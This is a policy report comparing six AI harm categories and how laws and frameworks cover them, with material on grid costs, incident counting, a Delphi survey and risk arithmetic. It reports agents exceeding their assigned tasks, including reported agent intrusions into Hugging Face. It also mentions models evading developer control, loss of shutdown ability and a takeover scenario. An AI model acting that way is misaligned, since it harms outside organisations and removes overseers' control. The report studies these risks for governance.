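It is also unsettled who will pay for grid upgrades and new generation. Consumer advocates from five states complained that FERC's June order to PJM did not deal with the cost of grid upgrades (Howland, 2026, *FERC fails to shield PJM consumers from data center transmission costs*). The Energy Department wants PJM to track whether each project opens, shrinks or is dropped, so that PJM can charge the cost of new generation to the customers responsible (Howland, 2026, *DOE presses PJM on ratepayer protections from large load costs*). Without such tracking, households could pay for a power plant built for a project that never opens.

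Most of the Texas grid is outside FERC's control, and in 2025 the state passed its own law, Senate Bill 6, which covers new loads of 75 MW or more. Developers must pay at least $100,000 for an initial study and disclose similar requests they have made elsewhere in the state, which should remove some duplicate projects from demand forecasts. In an emergency, the grid operator can order large loads that connected after 2025 to cut their demand or use backup power. Switching to backup helps here because the operator chooses when it happens, unlike the unexpected switch in Virginia.

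### Flexible demand and on-site power

Reserve capacity exists mainly for the few hours a year when demand is highest. A data centre that uses less power in those hours can connect with less new generation. In a 2025 study, Tyler Norris and colleagues at Duke University estimated that US grids could serve 76,000 MW of new load if that load cut its yearly consumption by an average of 0.25%, equivalent to about 22 hours of full shutdown. The estimate leaves out limits on transmission lines, so the real figure could be lower, especially where data centres cluster.

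A data centre can postpone some work, such as training a model, but users expect a chatbot to answer immediately. The owner may also lose more money by idling expensive chips than it saves on electricity. The IEA therefore suggests offering data centres faster grid connections in return for flexibility. For a company that would otherwise wait years, an earlier start could be worth far more than a lower electricity price.

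Some developers are building their own gas plants, but only about a fifth of the US projects that the IEA tracks by satellite have started clearing land or building. To get reliable power from gas alone, a site needs 30% to 70% more generating capacity than its demand, so a 100 MW data centre would need 130 to 170 MW. Gas turbines are in short supply, so building a plant may not be faster than waiting for the grid. A site that keeps a grid connection can still burden other customers if its generators fail when demand is high. In PJM, new types of service limit how much a data centre beside a power plant may draw from the grid, according to National Law Review's *FERC Takes Further Action on Co-Located Load* (2026).

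### When data centres can help a grid

More demand can lower bills as well as raise them, because much of the cost of a grid is fixed and a new customer can reduce everyone else's share. Suppose a grid costs $1 billion a year and delivers 10 TWh, or 10 cents per kilowatt-hour. If a data centre adds 2 TWh and the grid needs no new equipment, the average cost falls to 8.3 cents. If serving the data centre adds $300 million a year, the average rises to 10.8 cents, and other customers' bills rise unless the data centre pays the difference.

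The IEA similarly expects data centres to lower prices where there is spare supply and their demand is steady, and to raise them where supply is tight. PJM's auction results clearly show tight supply. But a technology company can still help there by signing a ten-year contract for a new plant, which lets the developer borrow money to build it. In June PJM began matching large customers with generators for such agreements.

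Data centres could also help keep the grid steady. The IEA expects them to have 20,000 to 25,000 MW of batteries worldwide by 2030, which could supply power during a shortage or absorb it when too much load disappears. Data centre owners will install these batteries mainly to protect their servers, so grid operators can count on them only if contracts or connection rules require the batteries to respond when the grid needs them.

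## Comparing the evidence and ranking the harms

The six categories are hard to rank because the evidence about them differs so much in kind and quality. A harm that researchers can measure well may look larger than one that nobody has found a way to measure.

### What each kind of evidence can show

Capability evaluations, which test what a model can do under set conditions, provide much of the evidence on cyber capability and agent actions. They can reveal a danger before it hurts anyone, and testers can repeat them for each new model. But the results depend on the conditions. AISI's hardest cyber range, for example, had no defenders. Evaluations also cannot show how many people want to misuse a model or how often they would succeed.

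Randomised trials are the best way to measure what AI adds, because they compare people who have it with similar people who do not. But they are slow and expensive, and their results may not apply in other settings. The wet-lab trial of 2025 was too small to reliably detect a doubling of the odds of success. Nobody could ethically run a trial of a complete biological attack, so researchers can test only parts of one.

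Incident counts show that harm has happened outside a laboratory, but they rarely show how common it is, because the number of occasions on which it could have happened is usually unknown.

Economic statistics cover far more people than any trial and go back many years, so they can reveal a fall in hiring that no single employer would notice. They don't show what caused it. Comparing occupations that are more and less exposed to AI narrows down the possible causes, but the dispute over young American workers shows that several can remain.

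The power grid has the most precise evidence of the six categories because its loads are metered. PJM knows roughly how much demand disappeared in July 2026 and how many minutes it took to rebalance supply and demand. But a site's meter does not separate the electricity used by AI from that used by video streaming in the same building.

Forecasts are often the only way to quantify the risk of something that has never happened. *Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) argues that AI poses a harder problem than unknown probabilities, because analysts have not thought of some of the events they need to assess. It proposes that one group write detailed disaster scenarios and a separate group of insurance underwriters estimate the likelihood and cost of each. US insurers already do something similar for terrorism. In a 2024 exercise, the government asked them to estimate their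 losses from a hypothetical radioactive car bomb at a particular street corner in Atlanta.

The evidence tends to be best for frequent, moderate harms and worst for rare, enormous ones. A government that waited for equally good evidence in every category would therefore neglect the largest possible losses.

The table describes typical cases.

| Category | Mechanism | Intent | Speed | Reversibility | Who bears the harm | Best evidence |
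|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber capability | Attackers use AI to find and exploit flaws | Deliberate | Hours to days | Backups can restore systems, but nobody can recall stolen data | Organisations and their customers | Cyber range tests and confirmed attacks |
| Agent actions | An agent goes beyond its assigned task | No person intends the harm | Minutes to days | Often repairable, at a cost | Outside companies and users | Investigations of real incidents, and repeated tests |
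| Biosecurity | AI helps someone make or release a pathogen | Deliberate | Long preparation, then fast spread | Deaths are permanent | Potentially anyone | One large wet-lab trial, and forecasts |
| Labour | Employers automate tasks and hire fewer people | Automation is deliberate, the harm a side effect | Months to years | Partly, though lost early experience is hard to replace | Young applicants and displaced workers | Payroll and government records |
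| Information | False answers, persuasion and impersonation | Mixed | Minutes for fraud, years for lost trust | Corrections help, but victims may not recover their money | Fraud victims, voters and people falsely accused | Persuasion trials and fraud complaints |
| Power grid | Demand outgrows supply, load drops suddenly, or someone attacks | Mostly unintended | Years for shortages, seconds for lost load | Operators can restore power, but customers have already paid higher bills | Households and businesses in the region | Metered loads and auction prices |

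### How the OECD counts AI incidents

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) runs *AIM*, a database of AI incidents and hazards. An incident is an event in which AI directly or indirectly leads to harm, such as injury, disrupted infrastructure or a violation of rights. A hazard is an event that could plausibly lead to such harm.

The counting is automatic, according to the OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*. A news service processes more than 150,000 articles a day and groups those about the same event. Language models then label each AI-related event as an incident, a hazard or unrelated, and check the label against the individual articles. If two of three articles describe a hazard, the event is labelled a hazard. Another model merges similar events.

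Qiao and colleagues used this database in their November 2026 report for the World Internet Conference, an international organisation based in China. They counted about 2,700 incidents and hazards in 2024, about 4,600 in 2025, and more than 4,600 in the first eight months of 2026. The monthly average rose from about 225 in 2024 to at least 575 in 2026.

Much of the two-and-a-half-fold increase in incidents could come from journalists writing more about AI rather than from AI causing more harm, since the OECD notes that incidents have fallen as a share of all AI news. The falling share does not show that AI is becoming safer, because it compares incidents with news coverage and not with how much people use AI. The OECD also changed its method in November 2024 and has been relabelling older records, which makes comparisons over time harder.

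Some recent entries show how loosely the database counts harm. One incident dated 1 December 2026 combines AISI's test on a simulated network, which harmed nobody, with a real attack on Canadian government networks. That attack, which exposed 125,000 documents, also has its own entry, so it appears twice. The database also lists as a hazard, under the same date, a former OpenAI researcher's warning that advanced AI could cause asset prices to collapse.

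The AI Incident Database, which is smaller and uses human editors, recorded 362 incidents in 2025, up from 233 in 2024, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026). Its records are more reliable, but it adds them slowly and is skewed towards English-language media and well-known cases. The OECD's total for 2025 is almost 13 times as high, partly because it includes hazards. The total rose by 55% in the AI Incident Database and by about 70% in the OECD's.

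Neither total can be used to rank the six categories, because a fake photograph of two actors and a breach of a government network each count as one incident. Slow harms are especially likely to be missing from the counts, since a company that stops hiring graduates may never make the news. The counts are more useful for noticing new kinds of harm and finding cases that deserve a proper investigation.

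### The June 2026 Delphi study

In a Delphi study, experts answer questions anonymously, read one another's answers and reasons, and can then revise their own. Saeri and colleagues used this method to compare 24 AI risks. They recruited 272 experts from 37 countries, of whom 214 completed all three rounds, which ran between September and November 2025. They published the results in June 2026.

For each risk in their own field, experts divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic. An expert who thought severe harm likely but catastrophic harm possible could assign 60 points to "severe" and 10 to "catastrophic". Catastrophic harm meant, for example, more than one million deaths, at least $100 billion in financial losses, or damage to society on a similar scale, such as the collapse of democracy worldwide.

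The experts did this for two scenarios up to 2030. In the first, governments and companies continued as before and added no new measures against AI risks. In the second, they took pragmatic, cost-effective measures. The table shows the average probability of catastrophe for the risks closest to the six categories.

| Risk in the study | Closest category | No new measures | With pragmatic measures |
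|---|---|---|---|
| Weapons and cyberattacks | Cyber capability and biosecurity | 21.0% | 12% |
| AI pursuing goals that conflict with human goals | Agent actions | About 17% | 9% |
| False information | Information | 12.8% | 5–10% |
| Inequality and unemployment | Labour | Above 10% | 11% |
| Environmental harm | Power grid (electricity use only) | Above 10% | 12% |

Weapons and cyberattacks were well ahead of false information without new measures, but with new measures they were level with environmental harm and only a point above inequality and unemployment. The experts seem to have thought that society could reduce the danger from weapons more easily than the other two. Saeri and colleagues suggest the drop may also have been larger because a risk with a higher starting probability has more room to fall.

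The exact order is unreliable. The 95% confidence intervals for weapons and cyberattacks (15.1% to 27.5%) and false information (8.9% to 18.1%) overlap. The top five risks by average severity scored between 3.44 and 3.49 out of 5, too close together to rank against each other.

Asking a different question also changed the order. When all the experts chose the three risks that worried them most, 26.8% included weapons and cyberattacks, more than chose any other risk. Overreliance on AI ranked eighth by this measure but twentieth by severity.

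### Limits of the Delphi figures

The 21.0% figure combines cyberattacks, biological weapons and autonomous weapons, so a government can't use it to choose between funding network security and DNA screening. A separate panel's July 2025 forecasts give a rough idea of how much biology might contribute. They put the risk of a large epidemic at 0.3% a year, or 1.5% a year with more capable AI, which comes to about 1.5% and 7% over five years. If these rates are right, most of the 21.0% must come from cyberattacks and autonomous weapons, though the two panels might simply disagree.

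Planners can learn even less about the grid from the study. Its "environmental harm" category covers energy use and carbon emissions but not blackouts or sudden losses of load, and only 34 experts rated it.

The thresholds are also hard to compare. A million deaths and a loss of $100 billion both count as catastrophic, which makes sense only if one death is equivalent to a loss of $100,000. The top level also includes human extinction, so an expert who feared extinction and one who feared an expensive cyberattack could give the same answer. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that the thresholds may not be equivalent.

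The financial scale also has a gap. "Severe" losses end at $10 billion and "catastrophic" ones start at $100 billion, so a $50 billion loss fits neither level. The researchers created the gap when they raised the catastrophic threshold from $10 billion because some risks already cause more damage than that each year.

The percentages are beliefs, since there is no record of many comparable five-year periods of AI development from which to calculate frequencies. Specialists also tend to give higher probabilities to extreme outcomes than forecasters with good track records do, and people who worry about AI may be more willing to join such a study. Saeri and colleagues found their results broadly consistent with forecasting platforms "within an order of magnitude". That is a loose standard, since 2% is within an order of magnitude of 20%.

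The experts finished the survey in November 2025. Since then, OpenAI's agents have broken into Hugging Face and models have defeated AISI's hardest cyber range, which might have raised the experts' estimates. The wet-lab trial has also reported its results, which might have lowered them. Repeating the survey with separate questions on cyberattacks, biological weapons and power failures would make it much more useful for setting priorities.

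### Sorting harms by urgency and consequence

Qiao and colleagues assess how urgent a situation is and how serious its consequences could be, then match it to a type of response. They do not calculate a probability for each harm. Urgency depends on how much harm is already happening, how fast it can spread, and how much time remains to intervene. Seriousness depends on how far the harm reaches, how long it lasts, and whether it is reversible.

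| Urgency | Consequences | Main response |
|---|---|---|
| High | Mostly local | Contain the harm quickly, warn people and help victims |
| Lower | Widespread and gradual | Monitor over the long term and adjust early |
| High | Widespread and hard to reverse | Test before deployment and prepare ways to intervene |
| Lower | Local and easy to correct | Manage routinely and review from time to time |

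Voice-cloning fraud fits the first row, because it is already common and each case usually affects one person or company. The loss of entry-level jobs fits the second. An AI-assisted biological attack fits the third, because an epidemic could spread before anyone had time to prepare.

Some categories need more than one row because the harms within them need different responses. A break-in at a small company needs to be contained quickly, while a model that can attack hardened networks needs to be tested before release. Rising electricity demand can be monitored over years, but before connecting a data centre, a grid operator has to know how it will respond to a voltage dip.

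The scheme's main advantage is that it does not rank unlike harms against each other. A labour ministry can track hiring while a health agency prepares for an epidemic, and neither has to prove that its problem is worse. But both may want the same money, and the scheme has no rule for dividing it. It also has no numerical thresholds, so two officials could put the same event in different rows. The report does not cover military uses of AI.

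### Why equal expected losses can be unequal risks

Suppose one harm costs $10 billion every year with certainty, while another has a 1% chance each year of costing $1 trillion. Their expected losses are the same:

1 × $10 billion = 0.01 × $1 trillion = $10 billion a year

Over ten years the first harm costs $100 billion. The second has about a 90% chance of costing nothing (0.99¹⁰ ≈ 0.904), so an agency relying on its own records would probably conclude that there was no risk. Carpenter and colleagues use the term "Lucretius problem" for this tendency to judge future risks only by past experience.

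How much worse the rare loss is depends partly on who has to absorb it. Economists often assume that losing a dollar hurts more when people have less money left, and represent this with the logarithm of income. On that assumption, the certain loss c that would be as bad as the 1% risk solves this equation:

ln(Y − c) = 0.99 × ln(Y) + 0.01 × ln(Y − 1,000)

Y is a country's yearly income, and both Y and c are in billions of dollars.

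| Yearly income | Certain loss that is equally bad |
|---|---|
| $30 trillion | $10.2 billion |
| $2 trillion | $13.8 billion |
| $1.1 trillion | $26.1 billion |

A very large economy that can spread the loss has little reason to treat the two harms differently. In an economy of $1.1 trillion, however, the rare loss would take more than 90% of a year's income, and avoiding it is worth more than twice as much as avoiding the certain loss. This calculation leaves out bank failures, political unrest and other effects that could make a sudden loss worse than its dollar amount suggests. Rare, severe harms therefore deserve extra weight, but how much depends on whether society could share the loss and recover from it.

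### Deaths, money and who pays

Comparing deaths with financial losses requires judging how much society should spend to prevent a death. The lone-attacker scenario under biosecurity adds 12,000 expected deaths a year. PJM's market monitor calculated that data centres, including planned ones, added about $9.3 billion to the cost of one capacity auction.

| Value of preventing one death | Value of preventing 12,000 deaths | Compared with $9.3 billion |
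|---|---|---|
| $100,000 | $1.2 billion | Smaller |
| $1 million | $12 billion | Slightly larger |
| $10 million | $120 billion | About 13 times as large |

The ranking changes when each death is valued at about $775,000. The first row uses the value implied by the Delphi study's thresholds, which most people would probably consider far too low. The estimate of 12,000 deaths is very uncertain, but at $10 million per death, the biological risk would still be larger even if that estimate were ten times too high.

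Total losses also don't show how much each person loses. A loss of $10 billion shared equally among the 67 million people PJM serves would be about $150 each. The same loss divided among 250,000 displaced workers would be $40,000 each, enough for some of them to lose their homes. A government that cares about hardship would rank the workers' loss higher.

Labour and the grid rank lower if harm is measured as the net loss to society rather than the loss to the people affected, because some of those losses are gains for others. Higher capacity prices hurt electricity customers but raise the income of power plant owners, so the cost to society is smaller than the cost to customers. Automation also benefits some people while harming others. An epidemic brings no comparable gain to offset the deaths.

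### Why risk matrices can mislead

Many organisations rank risks with a matrix, a table that combines ratings for likelihood and severity to give a priority. *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (Cox, 2008) showed that these matrices can produce seriously wrong rankings.

Suppose a matrix scores likelihood and severity from 1 to 3 and multiplies the scores. A yearly probability below 5% scores 1, and one above 50% scores 3. A loss between $5 billion and $500 billion scores 2, and a larger loss scores 3.

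| Risk | Likelihood score | Severity score | Priority | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% chance of losing $6 billion | 3 | 2 | 6 | $3.6 billion |
| 4% chance of losing $5 trillion | 1 | 3 | 3 | $200 billion |

The matrix gives the first risk twice the priority, although the second has an expected loss more than 50 times as large. This mistake is possible because each score covers a wide range. *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (2021) repeats an example from Cox in which a matrix from a US military standard reverses the order of two environmental hazards.

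Cox found that typical risk matrices can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small fraction, for example less than 10%, of randomly chosen pairs of hazards. They can also give the same rating to very different risks, and two people can rate the same risk in opposite ways. A matrix cannot show how to divide a budget, because it leaves out what each measure costs and how much risk that measure removes.

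Risk matrices perform worst when frequent harms are small and rare ones are large. Cox showed that they can then be "worse than useless", leading to worse decisions than choosing at random. AI harms partly follow this pattern, since voice-clone fraud happens every day and nobody is known to have caused an epidemic with AI's help.

The table of urgency and consequences from Qiao and colleagues looks like a risk matrix, but it is less prone to this mistake because it is used to choose a type of response instead of a priority. If an organisation turned its four rows into a ranking, Cox's objections would apply. He recommends using matrices cautiously and explaining the judgements behind them. For the six categories, that would mean publishing any rating with the probability range, the possible deaths and financial losses, and the people affected, so readers could see which assumption put one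 harm above another.

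## How the harms are linked

Several harms could happen in the same year for the same reason, so a ranking that treats each one separately leaves out how they are linked. Harms can be linked in three ways. Two harms have a shared cause if one development, such as a gain in general AI ability, makes both more likely. They form a chain if the first sets off the second. They have a shared weakness if many organisations depend on the same few suppliers or designs, so that one failure harms all of those organisations.

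| Link | Example | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Shared cause | General training in coding and reasoning makes a model better at hacking | Documented |
| Shared cause | The same gain in ability helps novices make a pathogen | Conjectured |
| Chain | Some data centres leave the grid, and the rise in voltage disconnects others | Documented |
| Chain | An AI cyberattack causes blackouts, then a market crash and riots | Conjectured |
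| Shared weakness | Many data centres have similar backup settings and leave the grid together | Documented |
| Shared weakness | An AI supplier fails and many banks lose an important service at once | Dependence documented, failure conjectured |

### Shared causes

Making a model better at general work can also make it more dangerous. Anthropic did not train Claude Mythos Preview on security tasks, according to *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*. Its hacking skill came from training in coding, reasoning and autonomous behaviour.

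The same skill can cause harm when a criminal uses the model or when an agent exceeds its task. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) describes stronger protections against harmful cyber actions by GPT-6 Astra, "whether that’s due to misuse or misalignment". Saeri and colleagues point out that a single model can also generate disinformation and speed up weapons development.

However, abilities do not all improve together. GPT-6 Astra is much better at attacking networks than at evading detection or choosing laboratory experiments, so a jump in cyber ability is weak evidence of an equal jump in biological risk. It is even weaker evidence of effects on labour and the grid, because those depend on how many employers adopt a better model and how much computing they use.

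Competition is another shared cause. Grey and Segerie call it a risk amplifier because a company under pressure from rivals may release a model before testing it properly. The company could skip tests of the model's hacking skills, its knowledge of biology or its obedience to limits.

The Federation of American Scientists' *Converging Risks* (2026), which draws on workshops with more than 300 people, represents risk as threat × vulnerability × consequence and argues that AI may raise all three. Because these are multiplied, moderate increases in each can produce a large increase in risk. If AI raised each by 50%, for example, the risk would be about 3.4 times as large (1.5³ ≈ 3.4), though nobody has measured these quantities for AI.

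### Chains from one harm to another

The clearest documented chain, the second wave of load loss in Virginia in July 2026, stayed within one category. Chains between categories have precedents that did not involve AI. In 2015, attackers broke into the networks of Ukrainian electricity companies and caused a blackout. Kasirzadeh gives the example of COVID-19, which began as a regional health crisis and disrupted economies and supply chains worldwide. An epidemic started with AI's help would presumably cost people their jobs in the same way.

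A chain also offers extra control points. If a hospital has its own generator, for example, a blackout need not become a medical emergency.

### Shared suppliers

A survey by the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority found AI from outside suppliers in 53% of the most important systems at UK financial firms, according to *Third-party AI reaches 53% of high-materiality systems at UK financial firms* (Wraight, 2026). That figure does not show how many suppliers the firms use, and fifty small suppliers would be safer than three large ones. The European Central Bank's *Financial Stability Review* (2026) describes "heavy reliance on a small cluster of third-party providers".

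Suppose 100 banks each lose their AI service on 1% of days. If every bank has its own supplier and the failures are independent, an average of one bank loses service each day, and ten or more lose it on only about one day in 13 million. If all the banks use the same supplier, the average is still one bank a day, but all 100 lose service together on three or four days a year.

A large supplier may be more reliable than a small one because it can afford better security and more backup equipment. If the supplier shared by all 100 banks failed on only 0.1% of days, the average number of banks losing the service would fall to 0.1 a day, but each failure would still affect all 100.

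### The chance of at least one catastrophe

Links between harms change the chance of a catastrophe even if the probability of each harm stays the same. In the Delphi study, experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe within five years without new measures. Suppose each of the 18 has a chance of exactly 10%. If they are independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe is:

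1 − 0.9¹⁸ ≈ 0.85, or 85%

If the 18 catastrophes always occurred together, the chance of at least one would be only 10%. Saeri and colleagues did not estimate the joint probability, but they expect the outcomes to be correlated and warn against reading the separate figures as a high chance of at least one catastrophe. Some of the risks also overlap, so one event might count as two catastrophes. For example, an AI that helped someone make a biological weapon could belong under both "weapons and cyberattacks" and "dangerous capabilities".

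In the middle row of the next table, the risks share a hypothetical cause, such as an unexpectedly large jump in AI ability, which has a 20% chance of occurring. Each risk has a 40% chance of causing a catastrophe if the shared cause occurs and a 2.5% chance if it does not, so its overall chance is still 10% (0.2 × 0.4 + 0.8 × 0.025 = 0.1).

| Assumption | At least one catastrophe | Six or more catastrophes | Average number |
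|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 85% | 0.6% | 1.8 |
| Shared cause | 49% | 16% | 1.8 |
| Always together | 10% | 10% | 1.8 |

The shared cause makes five years without a catastrophe more likely, but it also makes six or more catastrophes in that time about 25 times as likely. That many might overwhelm a government that could cope with one.

### Why spreading effort does not remove a shared cause

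Variance measures how widely a quantity can differ from its average. For a total made up of n losses, L₁ to Lₙ, it is:

Var(L₁ + … + Lₙ) = Σ Var(Lᵢ) + 2 Σ Cov(Lᵢ, Lⱼ)

The first sum adds up the variance of each loss. The second adds up the covariance of every pair, which is positive if two losses tend to be high at the same time and negative if one tends to be high when the other is low. If the losses are independent, the second sum is zero.

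If six harms each have a standard deviation of $10 billion a year and are independent, the standard deviation of their total is about $24 billion. If every pair instead has a correlation of 0.5, the standard deviation of the total is about $46 billion.

Insurers can cover thousands of houses against fire because most fires are unrelated. Covering more houses in the same town protects insurers much less against a flood that reaches the whole town. The basic insurance model that Carpenter and colleagues start from adds up losses whose sizes are independent. If AI losses share a cause, such a model would underestimate the chance of a very large total.

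If a government divides its budget equally among the six harms, each programme may reduce its own harm, but a sudden jump in AI ability could still strain all six programmes at once. To make the harms less likely to increase together, somebody has to act on their shared cause. Saeri and colleagues suggest that safeguards on the model itself, such as protecting it from theft and filtering its inputs, could reduce several risks together.

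### What an investment slump would change

Some harms could ease while others get worse. If AI investment slumped, companies would build fewer data centres, so electricity demand would grow more slowly, and automation might slow down too. But investors and lenders would lose money, and the losses could spread.

The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* of 26 November 2026 describes AI financing as "increasingly complex, circular and opaque". Financing is circular when, for example, a chipmaker invests in an AI company that uses the money to buy the chipmaker's chips. The ECB points out that this makes the real demand for AI hard to judge. The Bank thinks stress in one part of the financial system is increasingly likely to spread to others, and that several weaknesses could cause trouble at once.

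The Bank of England estimates that hyperscalers, the technology companies that run the largest data centres, are on course to issue more than $305 billion of AI-related bonds in 2026, more than double the previous year's amount (Morningstar, *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat*, 2026). It also estimates that their debts and off-balance-sheet commitments exceed $4 trillion. These could come under strain if investors lowered their expectations of AI revenue. In a severe shock, investors who had lost money on shares might sell other assets too, including government bonds.

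So far the damage has been limited. The Bank of England found that the UK financial system had been resilient despite repeated swings in expectations about AI companies' earnings.

A slump would not necessarily help workers or electricity customers. Routine jobs tend to disappear in recessions, and customers could be left paying for power plants that are no longer needed. Cyberattacks might hardly fall, because criminals could keep using existing models. The Bank is concerned about open-weight models, which people can download and run themselves, because their safeguards are easier to remove.

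### Decisive and accumulative catastrophe

Kasirzadeh distinguishes two ways in which AI could cause an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or a decline from which humanity never recovers. A decisive catastrophe is abrupt, and the usual example is a superintelligent system that takes control of the world's resources to pursue a badly chosen goal. An accumulative catastrophe follows years of smaller disruptions, which leave society too weak to survive a shock it might once have withstood.

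Kasirzadeh illustrates the second kind with a thought experiment set in 2040. Automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, deepfakes have made rational public debate almost impossible, and criminals can break into a great many household devices. Then an AI-driven cyberattack hits power grids on three continents. The blackouts crash already unstable financial markets, and riots follow. Years of disinformation have left people too divided to restore order, and regional conflicts grow into wars.

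The scenario links most of the six categories, and none of them has to cause the collapse alone. In *AI Survival Stories, Types of Risk, and the Precautionary Principle*, Vredenburgh draws on Kasirzadeh's distinction to argue that debates about existential risk should consider a wider range of causal mechanisms.

### How uncertainty grows along a chain

A sceptic can object that the 2040 scenario depends on too many guesses. Suppose it has five steps: the attack succeeds, the blackouts crash the markets, the crash causes widespread unrest, the unrest leads to war, and society never recovers. If each step has a 50% chance once the previous one has happened, the whole sequence has about a 3% chance (0.5⁵ ≈ 0.03). If the chance of each step could be anywhere from 20% to 80%, the chance of the whole sequence could range from 0.03% to 33%.

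Multiplying probabilities can also make a chain look less likely than it is. Riots are more likely during a long blackout than on an ordinary day, so an analyst who used everyday probabilities for the later steps would underestimate the chain's probability. There could be many other routes to collapse, including some nobody has thought of, so showing that one is unlikely doesn't rule out the rest. But Carpenter and colleagues think detailed scenarios can reduce excessive pessimism, because an implausible story is harder to rate as likely once it is spelled out.

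A related objection is that accumulative risk is too complex to predict. Kasirzadeh replies that this complexity is a reason to watch for early warning signs and to simulate how disruptions might combine. That is a good argument for monitoring, but it does not show how likely the risk is, and nobody yet knows how much disruption would bring society close to collapse.

Another objection is that earlier civilisations collapsed without ending humanity's prospects. Kasirzadeh replies that the modern world is much more tightly connected, as COVID-19 showed. The pandemic is good evidence that disruption can spread quickly across the world, but much weaker evidence for permanent collapse, since economies and supply chains largely recovered.

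Researchers and regulators can test individual links more easily than a whole chain. The Bank of England will include frontier AI threats in its 2027 test of how well financial firms withstand cyber incidents, according to Business Quarter's *Bank plans frontier AI stress test* (2026). The Bank is also preparing an exercise on how financial authorities would coordinate their response to simultaneous incidents. Both could show how far a failure might spread, without anyone having to estimate the chance of societal collapse.

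## What laws and company frameworks cover

Most laws on frontier AI deal with sudden disasters. They cover cyberattacks and biological weapons much better than lost jobs or higher electricity bills, mainly because of how they define harm.

### The EU Code of Practice

The European Union's AI Act places extra duties on developers whose general-purpose models carry "systemic risk", a risk of large-scale harm that comes with the most advanced capabilities. The Act presumes that a model carries this risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. The voluntary Code of Practice, published in July 2025, sets out one way to fulfil these duties. A developer that refuses to sign it, as Meta did, must comply with the Act in another way.

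The Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces the part of the Code on systemic risk. Developers that sign must always assess four named risks:

- **Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN):** a model makes such attacks or accidents easier or more damaging.
- **Loss of control:** people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model.
- **Cyber offence:** a model enables large, sophisticated attacks, including on critical infrastructure.
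- **Harmful manipulation:** someone uses a model to distort the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or of people who make high-stakes decisions.

The definition of manipulation leaves out many information harms, including a chatbot giving a voter the wrong polling date, because that is an ordinary mistake, and most voice-cloning fraud, because it targets a single victim.

Developers must also look for other systemic risks, starting from five broad types: risks to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole. The Code's examples include risks to economic security, critical infrastructure, the environment and democratic processes. These risks count as systemic only if they are specific to the most advanced capabilities, have a significant impact on the EU market, and can spread widely through products built on the model.

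A developer could argue that job losses are not specific to the most advanced capabilities, because older chatbots can replace some clerical work too. Electricity demand is even less likely to qualify, since it depends on the amount of computing and not on what a model can do. The Code therefore prompts developers to consider these harms but probably doesn't oblige them to act.

For each named risk, a developer must define measurable levels of capability, including at least one that its model has not reached. It may go ahead with a model only if it judges the risks acceptable. Otherwise it must add safeguards and reassess the risks until they are acceptable, according to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University.

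### The shared definition in California, New York and Illinois

California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed SB 53 in September 2025, a year after vetoing an earlier version. According to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The harm must come from a single incident in which the model does one of the following:

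- **Clause A:** gives expert-level help in creating or releasing a CBRN weapon.
- **Clause B:** carries out a cyberattack with no meaningful human oversight, or does something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it.
- **Clause C:** evades the control of its developer or user.

The single-incident requirement excludes most accumulative harm. AI-enabled fraud, for example, causes large total losses, but they are spread over thousands of separate cases. Higher electricity bills don't qualify either, because they aren't property damage and no model did anything on the list. The law also excludes falls in share prices, which would be much of the direct loss in a market crash.

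Clause B covers only AI that acts without meaningful oversight. In most of the attacks in the *AI Hacking Incidents* database, AI only assisted a person, so clause B would not apply to similar attacks, however much damage they did. The law does not define "meaningful", so it is less clear whether the clause would apply if a criminal gave an agent one instruction and left it to work alone.

SB 53 also excludes information that is publicly available in a similar form, but another AI model does not count as a public source. A developer therefore cannot excuse a dangerous answer by showing that a competitor's model gives the same one.

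New York's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* uses the same definition. Older summaries give a threshold of 100 deaths or injuries, which comes from an earlier version. The governor signed the final amendment in March 2026, and the law takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026).

Illinois adopted the same definition in SB 315, which its governor signed in July 2026. Most of the law also takes effect at the start of 2027.

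All three laws apply to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU threshold. Most duties fall on developers with yearly revenue above $500 million. These companies must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk, follow it, and summarise their risk assessments when they release a new model. None of the laws forbids developers from releasing models they consider too dangerous.

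### Independent audits in Illinois

From 2028, large developers in Illinois must hire an independent auditor every year. The main protections, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), are that neither side may have a financial interest in the other and that the auditor's pay cannot depend on the result. The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the audit report within 30 days of receiving it.

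According to Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026), regulation is shifting from having companies document their risk management to having them show that it works as intended. New York's lawmakers considered audits but left them out of the final law, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*.

The auditor checks whether a developer has complied with the law's framework requirements. The auditor could catch a company that skips a biological test it promised to run, but wouldn't look for harms outside the definition of catastrophic risk, such as lost jobs.

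### Reporting deadlines and penalties

| Rules | Deadline for reporting an incident | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|
| EU Code and AI Act | 2 days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure; 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach; 10 for a death; 15 for other serious harm | 3% of worldwide yearly turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| California SB 53 | 15 days | $1 million per violation |
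| New York RAISE Act | 72 hours | $1 million for a first violation, then $3 million each |
| Illinois SB 315 | 72 hours | $1 million for a first violation, then $3 million each |

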